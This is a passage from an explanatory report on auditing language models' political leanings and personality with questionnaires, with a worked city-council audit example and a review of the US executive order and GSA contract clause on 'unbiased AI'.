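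Companies may train assistants both to be agreeable and to avoid posing as human, which would produce this combination. But models from the same company often had very different scores. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score (−10.3), while GPT-5.4 was slightly above average (1.4). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5. If companies were training their models toward a particular position, the models did not reach it consistently.

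The figure of 47.1 per cent describes differences between summary scores, not between all the individual answers, and the weighting may have favoured a habit that affects many items at once. A set of questionnaires with fewer items on feelings might give a smaller component. The six rated properties together explained only 22 per cent of the differences in how closely items were linked to the component, which leaves much of its meaning unknown. A model's tendency to claim experiences is not evidence that it has them. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust personality profiles that list many separate traits for a model.

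### Repeatable behaviour, inaccurate description

Models might still have steady tendencies that questionnaires for people fail to capture. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for them with 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation, financial risk-taking and modesty. Each scenario offered two sensible ways to act, so that a model could not simply choose the more respectable one. For organisation, a model could start with a loose arrangement and adapt it, or set up fixed categories first.

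The scenarios came in four settings, in which the model said what it would do itself, advised a user on everyday life, recommended how to handle a task, or carried out the task. The researchers calculated how often each model chose a given option for each pattern, which gave a profile of 20 numbers. When they randomly split each setting's scenarios in half, the profiles from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93.

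The same models' questionnaire answers differed from these profiles by an average of 22.7 percentage points, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of the comparisons. The largest gap was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios. Taubenfeld and colleagues had seen signs of the opposite mismatch, so a fixed correction to self-reports would probably not work.

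Some of the 22.7 points may come from comparing ratings with shares of choices. The 0.93 doesn't show that the models differ much from each other, because each model's two halves would also match well if every model chose to avoid ethical risks and be organised. The models were also fairly old open ones choosing between prepared options. But erratic choices could not have produced such repeatable profiles, so stable tendencies can exist even where a questionnaire describes them wrongly.

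These tendencies do not amount to a value system that holds across situations. A model's profiles in different settings correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97 across models. The two kinds of advice gave similar profiles (0.89), but what models said they would do themselves matched their profiles in tasks less closely (0.63). For a typical pattern, the share of scenarios in which a model chose the same kind of option varied by 23 percentage points across the four settings. These results fit a default character that adapts to its job better than they fit one fixed ranking of outcomes. A developer who wants to know how a model will carry out tasks therefore has to test it on tasks, even if its profile as an adviser is highly repeatable.

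## How should a questionnaire audit be run, and what may it claim?

A model can behave differently as an adviser and as an agent, so an audit needs to start from a particular use. For example, a city council might want to put a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions, including ones about rent control and taxes. The procedure below combines published advice with controls that researchers have used in experiments.

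1. *Name the harm and the people it would affect.* Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match what users are likely to do in a specific application. The council's worry is that residents who ask about a disputed policy will hear only one side.
2. *Choose a reference point, then the items.* Santurkar and colleagues compared models with a population, but the council cares about even-handedness, so its reference is an even split. It writes 60 statements on local and national policy, half left-wing and half right-wing. Faulborn and colleagues balanced their statements in this way so that a habit of agreeing would cancel out. Ready-made quizzes need a closer look than they usually get. At least four studies used a political test from a website that also tells visitors which Greek god they resemble.
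3. *Allow neutral answers and refusals, and count them.* If a model takes a side only under pressure, Röttger and colleagues see no justification for drawing conclusions from the side it takes.
4. *Vary the wording, the order of the options and the language.* Röttger and colleagues want extensive robustness tests with every evaluation, because everything they changed affected the results. The council writes 20 wordings and shuffles the options. If many residents speak Spanish, it should repeat the audit in Spanish.
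5. *Vary who seems to be asking.* Törnberg and Schimmel did this by adding one sentence about the user. The council should report the results for each kind of user separately, since opposite shifts can cancel out in an average.
6. *Ask repeatedly.* Libovický recommends at least 100 samples. That was enough to steady a model's average answers, but comparing whole opinion distributions took several hundred. The settings belong in the report too, and eight of the twelve Political Compass articles that Röttger and colleagues reviewed left them out.
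7. *Add baselines.* Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models with a random answerer. Blandfort and Pawar also asked each model about AI agents in general, a control the council needs only if it asks the chatbot to describe its own behaviour.
8. *Check the result against text from real tasks.* Röttger and colleagues suggest looking at how political values appear in a model's writing instead of asking the model what its values are.
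9. *Report the spread, and keep the claim local.* Libovický advises using several measures of similarity, because they often disagree. Röttger and colleagues advise tying every claim to the setting that produced it.

### The council's results

The council scores the answers as Faulborn and colleagues did, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). It also reports the share of neutral answers, because a score near 0 does not show whether the model stayed neutral.

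The audit presents each of the 60 statements to the model in 20 wordings, 100 times per wording, and collects 120,000 short answers. The average lean is −0.30. A model would get this score if, for example, it agreed with the left-wing statements 45 percentage points more often than it disagreed, and disagreed with the right-wing ones 15 points more often than it agreed.

The averages for the 20 wordings have a standard deviation of 0.25. With k wordings and n repeats of each, the standard error of the overall average is

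SE = √(σ₍w₎²/k + σ₍r₎²/(kn))

where σ₍w₎ is the standard deviation between wordings and σ₍r₎ is the standard deviation between repeats of the same wording. With 100 repeats the second term is tiny, so the standard error is about 0.25/√20, or 0.056. The 95 per cent interval is −0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.056, which is about −0.41 to −0.19.

An auditor could collect as many answers by using one wording 2,000 times, but the first term would stay at 0.25². If the wordings follow a bell curve, a single wording leans right whenever it falls more than 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 standard deviations above the average. That happens about 12 per cent of the time, and repeating such a wording would make the wrong answer look more certain.

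These numbers support the claim that this version of the model tends to answer these statements in a left-leaning way. They do not support the stronger claim that it leans left in other settings, much less that it has a left-wing value system. The interval also applies only to wordings like the ones the council wrote. Another 60 statements might give a different average.

To find out what residents would read, the council takes 200 questions that people have sent to its staff and has several readers label the model's replies. Suppose 170 replies give both sides, 20 give only the left's arguments and 10 give only the right's. If both kinds of one-sided reply were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would turn up about one time in ten. The replies therefore give no firm evidence of a lean, although the questionnaire showed a clear one. The council could fairly write: "On our 60 statements,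 this version leaned left on average across 20 English wordings, though it leaned right with two of them. We did not find a clear lean in its replies to 200 residents' questions."

### What over-reading costs

If the council had stopped at the questionnaire and called the chatbot left-wing, it might have rejected a tool that presents both sides 85 per cent of the time. False alarms also become more likely as more models are given the same test. If 20 models are even-handed and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking biased by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

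A good score can mislead too. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, warns that companies can tune their systems to do well on popular benchmarks while problems remain in real use. Political quizzes are especially easy to tune for because their statements are public. A developer could train a model to answer all 62 Political Compass statements neutrally and leave its essays as slanted as before. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some items unpublished. A model that is much more balanced on the public items than on the private ones has probably been trained on the public ones.

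Rankings need more care than single scores. Suppose a rival chatbot has a true average of −0.20, with the same spread between wordings. If the council tested each model with one separately chosen wording, it would put the two in the wrong order about 39 per cent of the time. Even with 20 separate wordings for each, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −0.05 to 0.25, so the order would remain uncertain. Using the same 20 wordings for both models helps if rewording moves their scores in the same direction. If those scores had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would shrink to about 0.03 to 0.17.

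Rankings of real models can also change with the reply format and the measure used. Libovický compared four small models with American survey data. When the models took the most likely token at every step, Qwen was the closest of the four to the survey data if they replied with only a number, and the furthest if they reasoned first. When the models reasoned first and Libovický sampled many replies, EuroLLM ranked last on the average of its answers but second on their full distribution.

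The last problem is that readers may come to treat the model as a person with convictions. Someone who reads that a chatbot "believes in" rent control may expect it to hold that view tomorrow, or to have weighed the arguments. A questionnaire score supports neither expectation. Public interest makes this worse, because headlines have little room to describe a test's settings. The Washington Post, Forbes and Politico all covered one early study of ChatGPT's political bias.

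### What the US government asks for

In the United States, a claim about a model's politics can now affect a federal contract. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

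The order leaves vendors some freedom in how they comply. They can be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the specifications or the results of evaluations. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor still has not complied after being given time to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

The details came in December 2025 from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lists four things that agencies must request:

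- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary card describing the model, the system or the data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

None of these is a bias test, though summary cards often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. Vought's example is a test that uses paired prompts on political topics, similar to what Anthropic already does. A vendor may therefore offer a questionnaire audit as evidence, but the guidance does not require one.

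The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has since written its own contract clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft called for contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. Contractors objected. One industry coalition replied that companies that only resell or host a model cannot generally guarantee its neutrality, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

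The final clause, effective from 19 October, is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that formal rulemaking is still to come.

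The order still stands. On 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract wording (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

### Could a questionnaire supply the evidence?

A questionnaire is the wrong instrument for most of what the rules cover. Truth-seeking concerns factual answers, and an opinion item has no correct answer to check against. The ban on encoding partisan judgments depends on what the developer intended. An auditor cannot tell from a left-leaning score whether someone put the lean there or it came from the training text, and a score of zero does not rule out that someone tried to introduce one. The system prompt and training records are better evidence of intent.

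The GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" raises a more basic difficulty, because a questionnaire solicits opinions. If an auditor tells a model to pick a side and it says it opposes a tax, that opinion is not unsolicited. To catch unsolicited content, a tester would have to give the model ordinary government work, such as summarising a report on housing, and check whether political comment appears in the result. A political questionnaire would also have missed two of the order's own three examples of bias, because they concern pictures, including one case where a model changed the race or sex of historical figures.

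A questionnaire could still help detect change. An agency could run the same items, with the same 20 wordings, after every update. Comparing each wording's score with its earlier score removes much of the noise, so even a moderate shift would be noticeable and could prompt the agency to examine the model's writing more closely. The agency would have to decide how large a shift counts as material.

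Vought's guidance also allows for the kind of local test that Röttger and colleagues recommend. It says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that models serving the public may need extra documentation.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters see the order as an ordinary demand from a large customer. Trump said at the signing that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, praised the order for backing factual and neutral models at a time when AI may shape what billions of people believe. The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) shares the concern and argues that the government's purchases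 will influence how much the market values accuracy and neutrality. The left lean measured in models gives this case some support, especially since readers from both parties notice it in the models' answers.

Critics mostly object to who decides what counts as neutral. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, calls neutrality a worthy aim that does not translate into easily enforceable rules. The GSA's softer clause eased some of these fears. Will (2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, reacted with "Hallelujah" when she saw that most references to the principles had gone. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but said that "ideological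 content" could mean very different things to different people.

Hickok argues nearly the opposite, that the rules are too weak. Vendors evaluate themselves, the guidance does not require independent testing, and agencies need to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Users' reports of biased outputs also go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down.

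Both sets of critics have a point, and the choice of test matters to both. The order names only one example of an ideological dogma, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and a test for that alone would miss a slant in the other direction. Vought's version of the principle leaves the example out, and the paired prompts it suggests can detect unequal treatment of either side. But people outside the agency can check whether it applied such a test fairly only if they can inspect the items, settings and results. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, similarly argue for continuous monitoring so that both the public and policymakers can understand and have a say in how AI affects politics.
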